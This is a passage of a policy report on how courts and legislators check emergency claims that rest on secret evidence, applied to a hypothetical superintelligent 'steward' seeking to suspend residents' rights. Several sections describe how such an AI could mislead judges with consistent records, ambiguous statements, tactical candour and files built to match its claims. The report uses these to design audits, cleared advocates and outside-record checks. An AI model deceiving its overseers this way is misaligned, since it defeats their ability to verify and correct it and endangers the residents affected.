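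Judges can compare a claimed threat with the measures proposed to meet it without seeing any secret evidence, so they could test the steward's claim this way too. If the steward says the group might leave the city at any moment but asks to close only the roads, a judge who knows no biology can still ask why the trains should keep running. The steward might have a good answer that it can't safely give in public, and some courts hold closed hearings for such cases. But if it has no answer at all, the judge has a reason to refuse the request.

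### When officials withhold the evidence

In 1942 the American army began removing about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them American citizens, from the West Coast. Gordon Hirabayashi defied the army's curfew and Fred Korematsu refused to leave his home. The Supreme Court upheld Hirabayashi's conviction in 1943 and Korematsu's in 1944. In Korematsu's case, the majority accepted the army's judgment that it could not quickly separate the loyal from the disloyal. Justice Jackson objected that no court had taken evidence on whether the removal was necessary, and that the justices were relying on the unsworn word of John DeWitt, the general who had ordered it.

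In the early 1980s the researcher Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga and the legal historian Peter Irons found evidence that the government had withheld. DeWitt had written in the original version of his report that no amount of time would have been enough to tell who was loyal. This undermined the argument that time had been short, so the War Department had the report changed, and officials destroyed copies of the original. The report also alleged secret radio signals from the coast to Japanese ships, but the Federal Communications Commission had monitored the airwaves and told the army that it had found none. Justice Department lawyers tried to warn the Supreme Court about this in a footnote, but their superiors weakened it. Federal courts vacated Korematsu's conviction in 1983 and Hirabayashi's in 1987.

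The claim about radio signals was an ordinary physical one, and people with the right equipment had checked it during the war, but their result never reached the judges. The correction took about forty years and depended on a copy of DeWitt's original report that officials had failed to destroy.

### The case for deference

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule make the best-known case for leaving such decisions to the executive in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). In an emergency, they argue, governments must act quickly and often secretly, on information that judges lack and aren't trained to assess. Both governments and judges make mistakes, and Posner and Vermeule see no good reason to think judicial review would reduce the total, since it might block necessary measures as well as foolish ones. In this report's terms, they think any gain in soundness would bring too great a loss of completeness.

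Justice Kavanaugh raised a similar worry in the Supreme Court's Illinois case, although he agreed with the result. He imagined a mob about to storm a federal courthouse, with the army too far away to help. He thought the president presumably could not call in the National Guard under the majority's reading of the law.

David Cole replied in *No Reason to Believe* (2008) that courts have often restrained governments in emergencies, and that presidents have political reasons to overreact. Stephen Holmes, in *In Case of Emergency* (2009), challenged the assumption that urgency and rules conflict. He pointed out that emergency room staff follow strict protocols because they have no time to think everything through, and improvising under pressure leads to avoidable mistakes.

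The cases give mixed support to the argument from speed. Judge Perry ruled five days after the president called up the Guard, but she said some mistakes were inevitable when both sides were compiling evidence that fast, and Alito's criticisms suggest that she may have made some too. The argument from expertise looks weakest in the Japanese American cases, where the government knew more than the judges but used this advantage to mislead them.

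### Whether outsiders could see for themselves

One might infer that review works best when people outside the government can observe the facts. The cases fit this only roughly.

| Case | What people other than the claimant could observe | What the judges did about the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois and Oregon | Police and cameras recorded the protests | Disbelieved the official account |
| South Korea | Parliamentary votes and budget disputes were public | Found no emergency |
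| Belmarsh | Much of the intelligence was secret, but the law's gaps were public | Accepted the emergency and rejected the measure |
| Japanese American cases | Another agency had checked the radio claims, but the judges did not know its findings | Accepted the army's account |
| Alien Enemies Act | Officials had released an intelligence assessment of the gang | Accepted the president's account |

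The Alien Enemies Act case is the clearest exception. In May 2025 officials released an assessment in which American intelligence agencies concluded that Venezuela's leadership was probably not directing the gang. Southwick still accepted the president's contrary finding because he read *Ludecke* as forbidding courts to question it. Outside evidence is therefore not enough if the law stops judges from using it. In the Japanese American cases, people also had such evidence but could not get it to the judges.

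Caution is also warranted because these are only a few famous cases, and they differ in much besides what outsiders could see. The judges who deferred most to the executive about the facts were ruling during a world war, or under a law written with war in mind. Nor does a government loss always mean that review succeeded. The Belmarsh judges seem to have been right to accept that the threat was serious. Alito and Perry disagreed about protests that dozens of people had watched.

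From this evidence, outside observation seems to give judges a way they otherwise lack to catch a confident official in an error, though it doesn't guarantee a correct ruling.

### A threat only the steward can detect

If nobody else has seen any sign of the group or its pathogen, there is no equivalent of the Broadview police. A judge testing the claim has only the steward's word and whatever records it provides.

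The judge could still ask what the rules mean and whether the steward's stated facts fit them. He could also compare the threat with the proposed measures, as the Belmarsh judges did, and ask whether ordinary warrants would be enough, much as the South Korean judges asked about ordinary remedies. These checks would stop a steward that reported the facts honestly but overreached, and they might also expose a careless lie.

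These tests would work much less well against a steward that deceived carefully. The government lost in Illinois partly because its officials contradicted one another and left out awkward facts. A superintelligence could read every judgment in this area, keep its records consistent and request only measures that matched its story. It might even disclose a few awkward facts to seem candid. A judge should therefore be less reassured by a consistent account from the steward than by one from a government department, because the steward could produce one much more easily whether or not the threat was real.

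The steward's advantage in speed and expertise would be far greater than any president's, which on Posner and Vermeule's reasoning favours leaving the decision to it. Alito made a related point when he wrote that only a president and his subordinates could survey all the nation's military needs. But a larger advantage also makes it easier for the steward to mislead the court, and voters cannot remove it at the next election. Jackson's objection would apply more strongly than it did in 1944, because the judges would be relying on the steward's word about something nobody else had tried to check.

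To do better, a court would need the steward's underlying records in a form the steward could not alter after making its claim. The steward might reply that it cannot safely release them, as governments often tell courts.

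## The state secrets privilege and evidence the court never sees

American judges handle this reply under the *state secrets privilege*, which lets the government keep evidence out of a civil lawsuit if revealing it would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern rules in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), where it upheld the secrecy of a document the justices had not read.

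### The crash at Waycross

On 6 October 1948 an engine on a B-29 bomber caught fire over Waycross, Georgia. Civilian engineers were on board to help test secret electronic equipment. The plane crashed and nine men died. The widows of three of the engineers sued under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which makes the government liable for negligence much as a private person would be. They asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members.

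In *The State Secrets Privilege*, a critical history, Fisher (2007), a constitutional specialist at the Library of Congress, writes that the government's reasons for refusing to release the documents changed as the case went on. At first it relied on a 1789 law about the custody of official papers and did not mention military secrets. After Judge William Kirkpatrick ordered it to hand over the documents, Thomas Finletter, the Secretary of the Air Force, filed a formal claim that the plane had been on a confidential mission with confidential equipment. Reginald Harmon, the Air Force's senior lawyer, swore that releasing the documents would seriously hamper national security. He also offered to let the widows' lawyers question the surviving crew about anything unclassified.

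Kirkpatrick then asked for *in camera review*, in which a judge reads evidence privately, without the other side or the public seeing it. Another judge had done this in 1949 with a Navy report on a plane crash, found no military secrets in it, and ordered the Navy to give it to the person suing. The government refused to show the documents even to Kirkpatrick, so he treated its negligence as proven and awarded the widows $225,000. An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision six to three, and the widows settled for $170,000.

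### How a claim of privilege works

The head of the department that controls the information must first consider the matter personally and make a formal claim. The justices wanted to stop officials from invoking the privilege lightly. Elsea and Liu (2022), in *The State Secrets Privilege*, a guide for Congress, call this a largely procedural requirement that a written statement easily satisfies. It would be an even weaker safeguard if the steward could certify its own secrets. The steward's rules could instead require a human official to read the material and sign the claim, although the official might not understand what they were signing.

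The judge then asks whether there is a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military matters that ought to stay secret. The government must show this, but the judge must avoid forcing it to reveal the secret in doing so. If the circumstances alone convince the judge, he should not insist on reading the evidence, even in private. *American Constitutionalism* (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013) reprints an edited version of the opinion, in which the justices reasoned that the plane had gone up to test secret equipment, so a report on its crash might well mention that equipment.

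The judge should examine the claim more closely when the other side has a strong need for the evidence, and he may decide to read the evidence himself. The justices thought the widows' need was weak because the widows could question the crew. But once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, even the most compelling need cannot overcome the privilege.

If a court upholds the privilege, it excludes the evidence. Some judges then let the case continue, so that the person suing can try to prove it by other means, while others dismiss it. In 2006 a court dismissed a suit by Khaled El-Masri, who said that the CIA had illegally detained him and that he had been tortured. A separate rule, established in *Totten v. United States* (1876), requires a court to dismiss a suit if its whole subject is a secret. In that case, a dead spy's estate sued for his pay.

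Fisher objects mainly to the test of reasonable danger. A judge who hasn't seen the document has only the government's description of it, and the government is a party to the case. The justices worried that every further reader might put the secret at risk. But Congress has since given judges access to highly classified information, through laws of 1974, 1978 and 1980 that Fisher (2008) lists in *Examining the State Secrets Privilege*, his testimony to a Senate committee.

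### What the accident report contained

The government eventually released the report, but accounts differ on when. Inside the Air Force (2003), a trade newsletter, gives 2000, while the ABA Journal's *March 9, 1953* (2015) gives 1996. The Los Angeles Times' *A Daughter Discovers What Really Happened* probably explains the difference. In 1996 the Air Force opened all its accident reports through 1955. In February 2000, Judith Loether, who was seven weeks old when her father died in the crash, found a website that sold them and bought the report for $63.

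In *Statement of Judith Loether*, Loether (2008) told a House subcommittee that she had hoped to learn about her father's secret project from the accident report, but instead read about a series of mistakes. With engine 1 on fire, the pilot shut down engine 4. The flight engineer, who was supposed to cut the fuel to the burning engine, cut it to engine 2, which left the bomber flying on one engine. The Air Force had also never installed a heat shield meant to prevent such fires. The report did not describe the mission or the equipment, and it wasn't stamped "SECRET". Fisher adds that nobody had briefed the civilians on parachutes or emergency exits before the flight, and that the government had falsely told the widows it had prescribed no engine modifications to reduce the risk of fire.

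On this reading, officials claimed secrecy to hide negligence. Loether and other relatives went back to court, alleging that the government had defrauded the judges in the original case.

The government read the report differently. The Justice Department's 2006 brief, *Herring v. United States*, notes that the report named the 3150th Electronics Squadron and mentioned that the squadron's projects needed aircraft that could drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or higher. The Air Force had feared that such details could expose Banshee, a project to build a pilotless guided missile. The report also described the B-29's engine faults and how to fix them, which a trial judge thought could have helped an enemy. The brief adds that the widows settled before any judge had reason to look further into the privilege claim.

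In 2005 the Third Circuit, the appeals court that had once ruled for the widows, refused to reopen the case. Writing for the panel in *Herring v. United States*, Aldisert (2005) held that fraud on the court requires an intentional fraud by an officer of the court that is directed at the court and deceives it. Because the families were alleging false sworn statements, they also had to show that the statements had no truthful interpretation. Finletter had objected to revealing the plane's mission or "information concerning its operation or performance". The families thought "its" referred to the secret equipment. Aldisert thought it more naturally referred to the bomber, which was how the widows' own lawyers had read it in the 1950s. On that reading the claim was true, because the report did contain information about how the bomber worked.

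The refusal seems defensible as a ruling on fraud. The families suspected that officials had lied to create a test case for the privilege, but the government's original Supreme Court brief gave military secrets only a few pages and relied mostly on a broader claim. The government's case for keeping the report secret, however, looks weak. Newspapers had reported the secret equipment the day after the crash, and Fisher notes that dropping bombs is a bomber's ordinary function. The Justice Department replies that a news story is not official confirmation. That may be a reason not to publish the report, but it hardly explains why Kirkpatrick could not read it in his office.

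The argument over "its" also suggests that anyone questioning the steward should insist on specific claims. Fisher observes that apparently none of the original judges asked the government outright whether the documents themselves contained secrets. In the later litigation, government lawyers argued that Finletter and Harmon had never made any specific statement about the contents. A superintelligence could write sentences like Finletter's at will, each open to both a truthful and a misleading interpretation. A specific claim such as "page 12 identifies an informant" can be shown to be false, whereas "release would harm public safety" is almost impossible to refute.

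### The privilege since Reynolds

The Supreme Court strengthened the privilege twice in March 2022. In one case, Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantanamo Bay whom American officials had mistaken for a senior member of al-Qaeda, wanted evidence from former CIA contractors for a case in Poland. The Ninth Circuit, an appeals court, ruled that some of it could not be a state secret because it was already public. The European Court of Human Rights had concluded that the CIA had held him in Poland, and the contractors had already testified or written about much of his treatment, according to NAAG's *Supreme Court Report*, a digest from the association of state attorneys general. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that courts cannot remove the privilege from information that appears to be public if the government has never confirmed or denied it. Justices Gorsuch and Sotomayor dissented and, according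 to SCOTUSblog, accused the government of using the privilege to avoid embarrassment.

The second case, *FBI v. Fazaga*, concerned Muslims who said the government had spied on them illegally. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, judges must review secret material when they decide whether surveillance was lawful. The Ninth Circuit concluded that this procedure displaced the privilege, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justia's *Federal Bureau of Investigation v. Fazaga* (2022) notes that the Act does not mention the privilege. So if the people writing a steward's rules want a judge to read the evidence in every case, they should state that no claim of secrecy overrides this requirement.

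The Los Angeles Times counted five formal claims of the privilege between 1953 and 1970 and 50 between 1970 and 1994, an increase from about one every three years to about two a year. Lawyers cite *Reynolds* far more often than that to encourage judges to defer, and the count leaves out those citations.

In March 2025 the Justice Department invoked the privilege in a case about removals under the Alien Enemies Act and refused to give Judge James Boasberg details of flights that had taken detainees to El Salvador. More recently, Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege* reported that the government had used the privilege to defeat a patent and copyright suit over identification software.

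Judges may uphold such claims without reading the evidence, so counting how often they uphold them would not show how many were justified. By that measure, the claim in *Reynolds* would count as justified. Documents that later become public are a better test, and some of them suggest exaggeration. In 1971 the government's lawyer, Erwin Griswold, warned the Supreme Court that publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War, would gravely endanger the country. As Fisher told the senators, Griswold conceded in a 1989 newspaper article that he had seen no sign of such danger. But this test is biased against the government, because the secrets that most need protecting are the least likely to become public.

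### The mosaic argument

A judge can sometimes protect a secret by blacking out a few lines and releasing the rest. Intelligence agencies often object that facts which look harmless separately can reveal a secret in combination, an argument known as the mosaic theory. Elsea and Liu explain that the theory assumes judges are poorly equipped to recognise such combinations. A judge who accepts it will probably defer more to the agency.

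In the accident report, for example, the name of the 3150th Electronics Squadron would have meant nothing to most readers. But a Soviet analyst who already knew which companies supplied the squadron might have combined the name with the altitude and the type of aircraft to guess what weapon it was developing. The danger of releasing a document depends partly on what its reader already knows, which a judge cannot learn from the document itself. Aldisert accepted a version of this argument in a footnote, where he considered it nearly impossible to determine which seemingly insignificant details would have interested a Soviet spy fifty years earlier.

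This is the closest legal parallel to the comprehension gap. If Kirkpatrick had read the whole report in private, he might still not have known whether the squadron's name mattered, and he would still have had to rely on the Air Force's judgment. But he would have learned about the missing heat shield and realised that the Air Force had a motive for hiding the report. Similarly, a verifier who cannot tell how important the steward's evidence is may still notice that it contains something embarrassing to the steward.

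Officials can make the mosaic argument about anything. The privilege has protected the purchase and inspection records of a government mail truck. It has also protected an FBI file on a sixth-grade boy who received a lot of foreign mail because he was writing an encyclopedia for school. An agency can make the argument just as easily about a harmless page, so the argument alone is almost no evidence that a page is dangerous (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). To support the claim, the agency would have to tell the judge in private which other facts complete the picture and what they would reveal. The judge could then check whether an enemy could plausibly get those facts and whether the secret follows from them.

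The steward could use the mosaic argument in two ways. It might refuse to release shipping records because, together with other records, they would show plotters how it finds them. It might also argue that forty ordinary purchases, none of them suspicious alone, together prove that a group has a pathogen. A superintelligence would presumably be much better than people at seeing such patterns, which makes its claim more credible but also makes a false pattern harder for anyone else to spot.

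### Using secrecy to gain a power

In *Reynolds*, the government was trying to avoid paying damages. Keeping the report secret denied the widows evidence they wanted, but it did not prove anything in the government's favour. The steward would be asking for much more, because the verifier would have to count evidence he has never seen as a reason to give the steward power over a city.

When the American government brings a case, judges have often made it either disclose the evidence it wants to keep secret or give up the case. Fisher describes a 1944 prosecution that depended on whether a company at Hanford, a site for the secret atomic bomb project, was working for the government. Prosecutors offered an army major's testimony instead of the contract, and the judge dismissed the case. They then asked him to reopen it, gave the court the contract, and won a conviction. In 1958 an appeals court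 dismissed a suit by the Secretary of Labor because he would not produce four witness statements. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the government accused a contractor of breaching a contract, but the contractor's defence depended on secret stealth technology. The Supreme Court left both sides where they had stood before the lawsuit.

These cases support a stricter rule for the steward, under which evidence counts towards suspending rights only if the verifier has at least read it. If the steward will not show its evidence, the city's residents keep their rights. *Reynolds* partly supports this rule, because it calls for a deeper inquiry when the other side has a greater need for the evidence, and people about to lose their privacy and freedom of movement have a very strong need.

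Kirkpatrick went further and treated the government's refusal as proof against it. That would be too harsh on a steward whose supporting evidence really was dangerous to show. It seems fairer to give the withheld evidence no weight either way. But a verifier who has reason to think the steward is hiding something that would undermine its claim could follow Kirkpatrick and treat the refusal as proof against the steward.

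The best argument against a stricter rule is that refusing the steward could do far more harm than abandoning a prosecution. A guilty person may go free if prosecutors keep their secret, but thousands of people may die if the steward keeps its secret and is right about the pathogen. The rule could reduce the risk of rejecting a true claim in two ways. The steward could black out the instructions for making the pathogen, since the verifier only needs to know that the group has it. Unseen evidence could also still justify a modest first step, such as sending police to watch a flat, which might produce evidence that other people can examine.

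Governments already gain some powers by using secret evidence. For example, an American surveillance court approves wiretaps without notifying the targets. But its judges read the government's application first, whereas the Supreme Court in *Reynolds* ruled without reading the document the government withheld.

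## Secret courts and security-cleared advocates

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the American government may secretly wiretap or search people it suspects of working for foreign powers. Congress created it in 1978, and the Chief Justice picks its members from ordinary federal judges. Its hearings are *ex parte*, meaning only the government's side is present.

A court hearing the steward's claim about the pathogen might also have to start without the suspected group, because inviting the group would warn it. The surveillance court has worked this way for almost fifty years, and investigators have compared some of its cases with the FBI's files, so there is unusually good evidence of what can go wrong.

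### From an agent's request to a court order

The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) describes each stage of a surveillance application. An FBI agent fills in a form explaining why the target is probably a foreign agent and why the FBI needs this kind of surveillance. Supervisors and lawyers at several levels of the FBI approve the form. A Justice Department lawyer then uses it to draft the application, and the agent confirms the facts. The court receives a proposed version at least a week before the government wants a hearing, so the judge can ask questions or object. The FBI's director or deputy director must certify that normal investigative techniques could not reasonably obtain the information, and the Attorney General or a senior deputy approves the final version.

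To grant the order, the judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and uses, or is about to use, the phone or place in question. An order against an American can last up to 90 days, and the government can apply to renew it.

The judge relies on the government's declaration that the facts are sound. To support that declaration, the FBI agent compiles a *Woods file*, named after the FBI lawyer who devised the procedure. It should contain a document backing every factual statement in the application. If the application cites an informant, the agent must confirm the description of the informant's reliability with the informant's handler. For a renewal, the agent must check every old fact again. The agent and a supervisor sign a form to confirm they have compared each statement with the file. The FBI adopted these rules in April 2001, after the court complained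 about errors in 75 applications.

### What an approval rate can show

The court has long had a reputation as a rubber stamp. The Washington Times (2018) reported that it had rejected only 21 applications in roughly its first 40 years. More recent figures vary greatly depending on who compiles them.

The Department of Justice (2026) told Congress that in 2025 it filed 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance. The court approved all of them and modified eight of the orders. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts instead starts from the proposed versions, so its figures include requests that the government rewrote or dropped after learning that the judge would not grant them. The table gives its figures for wiretaps, physical searches and applications that combine the two.

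| Outcome | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Granted as proposed | 228 (74%) | 157 (61%) |
| Order modified | 64 (21%) | 82 (32%) |
| Denied in part | 15 (5%) | 15 (6%) |
| Denied in full | 0 | 3 (1%) |

On this count, the judges changed or refused 100 of 257 proposals in 2025. Some of the changes may have been small, since adding a reporting requirement counts as a change, just as shortening the surveillance or redefining its target does. But the count leaves out cases where a judge's questions made the government supply more facts without changing the order. The difference in counting probably explains part of a jump in 2017, when the courts' office recorded 26 full denials and 50 partial ones, more than the old count's total for four decades.

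As with rulings on state secrets, even an accurate approval rate would not show how many approvals were justified. Suppose officials know the legal standard and file mostly strong cases, so that 98 of every 100 applications deserve approval. A perfect judge would approve 98%, and a judge who approved every application without reading it would approve 100%. To tell these judges apart, someone would have to check how each ruled on the two bad applications.

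A high rate of modification has a similar weakness, because a judge can shorten an order or narrow its target without noticing that a fact in the application is false. The only way to estimate how many false claims get past the judge is to examine the files.

### The Carter Page applications

In December 2019 the inspector general reported seventeen significant errors and omissions in four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign whom the FBI suspected of working with Russia. Judges had approved all four, an initial application and three renewals.

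One of them involved Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whose reports the FBI used as evidence. The applications overstated how much of his earlier information other people had corroborated, and implied that prosecutors had thought it reliable enough to use in court. The Woods procedures required Steele's handling agent to approve this description, but nobody showed it to him, and he later said he would have rejected it. The FBI also kept relying on Steele's reports in the renewals after his main source had contradicted them on several critical points.

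In another instance, an FBI lawyer altered an email about Page's past relationship with another government agency, and later pleaded guilty to a crime. The Justice Department later conceded that at least the last two applications had not established probable cause. The inspector general found no documents or testimony showing that political bias had led the FBI to seek the wiretaps, but he also did not get satisfactory explanations for the errors.

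A judge could not have learned of these problems from the applications. Their description of Steele was clear and plausible, and a judge had no reason to call his handler.

### The audit of 29 other applications

The inspector general's auditors then examined whether the Page case was unusual. They visited eight FBI offices and selected 29 of the 3,399 applications that concerned Americans over five years. They chose these applications using their own judgment, so the error rates may not hold for the rest.

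The FBI could not find the original Woods files for four of the 29 applications, and it did not know whether three of those files had ever existed. In each of the other 25 applications, the auditors found statements that the documents contradicted, did not clearly support, or did not mention. They found an average of about 20 problems per application, and about 65 in the worst one.

The surveillance court ordered the department to explain how serious the problems were. After FBI lawyers reviewed all 29 applications, the department reported 209 errors in 27 of them. Of these errors, 162 related to concerns the auditors had raised. In another 209 places, by coincidence the same number, the Woods file lacked proper support, but the FBI found it elsewhere. The two applications without known errors had also broken the procedures, because one had no Woods file and the other's was incomplete. The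 FBI then checked its records for more than 7,000 applications, and at least 183 of the Woods files were missing or incomplete.

The department replied that most of the errors were minor. It considered only four of the 209 material, meaning they could have influenced the judge's decision on probable cause, and said none had undermined a decision. The remaining 205 included 38 typing errors and 42 wrong dates. The FBI added that all 29 applications came before the more than 40 reforms its director had ordered after the Page report.

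The typing errors do support the department, but it was judging its own errors, and some of its judgments look lenient. It classed as "non-material" a statement that the target had returned from the country whose spying worried the FBI. According to the file, he had returned from a different continent. The other evidence against him may have been strong, but a judge would probably have wanted to know about the mistake. The department did class as material a statement that a target had expressed support for an organisation, because the application left out evidence that he had said this to provoke a response from law enforcement.

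The auditors may also have missed more serious errors, because they checked whether the file supported the statements in each application but did not look for relevant facts that had been left out. Some of the worst problems in the Page case were omissions. Department lawyers began reviewing a sample of applications for omissions in May 2020.

This happened under a procedure designed to prevent it. Supervisors had to certify that they had checked every statement, but the files generally showed little sign of how thoroughly they had done so. The department and the FBI also reviewed applications for accuracy themselves, but department lawyers used to tell field offices in advance which ones they would examine. They have since stopped doing so.

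Locke Step's newsletter article *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* draws an encouraging lesson from the Page case. Investigators could count the errors because officials had sworn to specific written statements. When the FBI searches messages it has already collected, nobody swears to anything and the search leaves only a log entry. This is another reason to insist on specific claims from the steward. But logs are useful too. The article cites a court opinion that counted more than 278,000 improper searches.

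### Outside lawyers who advise the court

A *cleared advocate* is a lawyer with a security clearance who sees secret evidence and either argues against the government's case or advises the court. Since 2015 the surveillance court has had a group of cleared advocates to call on, known as *amici curiae*, or friends of the court. It must appoint one when an application raises a new or significant question of law, unless it finds this inappropriate, and may appoint one in any other case. According to EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)*, amici have advised on whether the government could keep phone records after the law changed, and whether it could use partly automated checks on immigrants it had no reason to suspect.

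Courts rarely appoint security-cleared advocates, known as amici. In 2024 the surveillance court and its appeal court made seven appointments, involving five people, while the surveillance court received 352 applications. At most one in 50 applications therefore had an amicus, and probably fewer, because two amici in the same case count as two appointments. Some appointments may have concerned Section 702, a programme that collects foreigners' messages without individual court orders. Since April 2024, the court must normally appoint an amicus when it reviews that programme, unless this would cause undue delay.

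In a January 2025 opinion, the court refused to let the FBI use a secret surveillance technique (ODNI, 2025). The FBI had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using, or about to use, each phone or place the FBI wanted to monitor. The court had appointed an amicus, but the judge might have reached the same conclusion without one.

The main limitation is that amici mostly advise on the law. The errors in the Page applications were factual, and a lawyer asked to interpret a statute would have had no reason to check whether Steele's handler had approved a paragraph. After that scandal the court did appoint David Kris, a former senior Justice Department official, to assess the FBI's plans for preventing such errors. An amicus also advises the judge and does not represent the target, so nobody involved has a duty to oppose the wiretap.

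### Special advocates in Britain

Britain gives the absent person a *special advocate*, an independent barrister with a security clearance who attends the secret part of the case. Parliament created the role in 1997 for immigration cases involving national security, and later extended it to other hearings, including some ordinary civil cases. The advocate can argue that the government should disclose more of its evidence, and can challenge whatever remains secret, for example by questioning the government's witnesses.

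A special advocate may talk freely to the person he represents until he reads the secret evidence. After that, he generally may not discuss the case with them. He can ask the court for permission, but the government sees the request and can object, and special advocates have seldom thought it worth asking.

This rule protects the secret, but it removes the easiest way to discover that the evidence is wrong. Suppose a secret file says that a woman bought a fermentation tank, a temperature controller and several kilograms of yeast. The special advocate can argue that these purchases prove little. The woman could explain that she brews beer and show him the bottles, but she doesn't know that the file mentions the tank, and he may not ask her about it.

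Special advocates have still made a difference. In 2004 a Libyan man known as M won his release after the tribunal examined the secret case against him, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision. The government also gave conflicting secret evidence about a false passport in two cases, which came to light in 2006 because the same special advocate happened to be working on both.

That was partly luck, but a court could use the same method on purpose. The steward will presumably make many reports over the years, and an advocate who could read all of them would be better able to spot a contradiction than one who saw only the latest.

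In 2011 a large group of special advocates told the government that secret hearings were inherently unfair, even with the advocates' help.

### How much the person must know

Some of the Belmarsh detainees took their case to the European Court of Human Rights. In *A and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), the judges considered whether men held on largely secret evidence had been able to challenge their detention properly. They accepted that a special advocate could help, but thought the advocate could do little unless the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give useful instructions.

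Under the resulting rule, the government may keep some evidence secret, but it must tell the person enough to answer the case against them. A hearing is unfair if the government discloses only general assertions and the court bases its decision solely or decisively on secret evidence.

The judges applied this to each man separately. Five had received detailed allegations, such as that they had bought particular communications equipment or met named suspects at stated times and places, so the judges found their hearings fair in this respect. The government had accused two others of raising money for terrorists and shown them evidence about the money, but it kept the evidence linking the money to terrorism secret. It had told another two little more than that it thought they belonged to extremist groups. The judges ruled that these last four had not been able to challenge the case against them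 effectively.

The two fundraising cases suggest what the steward would have to disclose. It might readily tell a suspect that it knew about his laboratory equipment but withhold its reasons for thinking he was making a pathogen. An innocent suspect would need to know those reasons to rebut them.

The rule can cause true claims to fail. Later in 2009 the House of Lords applied it to control orders, which imposed curfews and other restrictions on terrorism suspects. Lord Hoffmann believed the European ruling was wrong and might destroy the control order system, and he agreed only because he thought British judges had to follow it. Ministers did drop some orders rather than disclose more, and some of those suspects may have been dangerous.

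British judges have also limited the rule. In *Tariq v. Home Office* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the government did not have to disclose as much to an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance, because his liberty was not at stake. Closing the roads out of a city and searching its homes seems closer to a control order than to the loss of a clearance, so there is reason to require disclosure from the steward.

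### A power that outlived its law

Section 702 lets intelligence agencies make American phone and internet companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. Each year, judges approve a certification that sets the programme's scope, but they do not approve individual targets. When an American writes to one of those foreigners, the message can end up in the programme's database, which the FBI can search for the American's name without a warrant.

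In 2026 Congress could not agree on whether Section 702 should require warrants. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* records that the House voted 235 to 191 on 29 April to renew the law until 2029, but the Senate voted 52 to 47 on 5 June against taking up the bill. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported on 11 June that the House had failed to pass a short extension, and Section 702 lapsed the next day. Locke Step reports that House Democrats objected to the president's acting intelligence director, while nineteen Republicans voted no because the bill did not require warrants.

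The collection continued anyway, because the surveillance court had approved a certification in March and the law allows collection until that certification expires on 17 March 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). In November Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. He still wanted a quick renewal, in case companies stopped complying.

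Congress had not renewed the law by early December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach renewal to the annual defence bill before a new Congress took office in January. Reform groups objected that this would prevent a separate vote on warrants. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported that some lawmakers feared the defence bill itself would fail for the first time in decades.

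Suppose the steward's power to suspend rights expires every year unless legislators renew it, but each order issued under that power lasts twelve months. An order issued the day before the power expires would then stay in force for almost another year, even if legislators refused to renew the power. The steward's rules should say that existing orders lapse along with the authority behind them, perhaps after a few days in which officials can wind them down safely.

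### Opening the steward's files

A court could require the steward to support each statement in its emergency claim with a document, as the FBI is supposed to do in a Woods file. The steward could probably do this far more neatly than the FBI and could easily supply a million pages of documents, but getting someone else to check them would be difficult.

Checking a random sample of the steward's statements would probably reveal frequent misrepresentation, but could miss rare cases. If one in ten statements misrepresented its source, checking 30 would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one that did. If only one in a hundred did, the chance would fall to about 26%. A careful liar would need only one false statement, such as a claim that the group's culture is alive. So the checkers should examine every statement the request depends on and sample the rest. They should choose the sample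 after the steward has submitted its claim, for the same reason that department lawyers stopped warning FBI offices.

They would also need access to records that the steward had not selected. A file assembled by the steward could support every sentence of its claim and still omit that the yeast went to a brewery. The FBI's errors came to light because its files contradicted its applications. A superintelligence that wanted to deceive the court would make its files match its application, so checkers should compare important statements with copies held by someone else, such as the shipping company or the bank.

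A cleared advocate for the city's residents could direct this work and argue against the request. He should be free to challenge facts as well as law, since the main issues in the Page case were factual. He could read the secret evidence, but he might understand the steward's inferences no better than the judge does, so he might need technical help, possibly from a second AI system that argues against the steward.

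The hearing also need not stay one-sided for the whole 30 days. Secrecy is strongly justified before the suspension begins, because a warning could lead the group to flee or release the pathogen early. That reason is much weaker once police have closed the roads and started searching homes, because the group then knows that something is wrong. A court could allow the first few days of the suspension after an *ex parte* hearing, then end it unless the steward discloses enough for residents to answer. The woman with the fermentation tank could then explain it to a judge within a week.

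## Legislators and inspectors with access to secrets

A judge sees secret evidence only when someone brings a case, but Congress gives some of its members and a few officials standing access to secret programmes, so they can follow the same agency for years. Similar overseers could watch a steward long before it asked to suspend anyone's rights.

### What each overseer may do

The House and Senate created their intelligence committees in the 1970s, after the press exposed abuses by the spy agencies. The president must keep the committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including failures and illegal acts. The Congressional Research Service's guide to these duties, *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023), shows that the executive keeps considerable discretion over what it reports. Outside covert action, for example, each agency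 decides which of its activities it must report.

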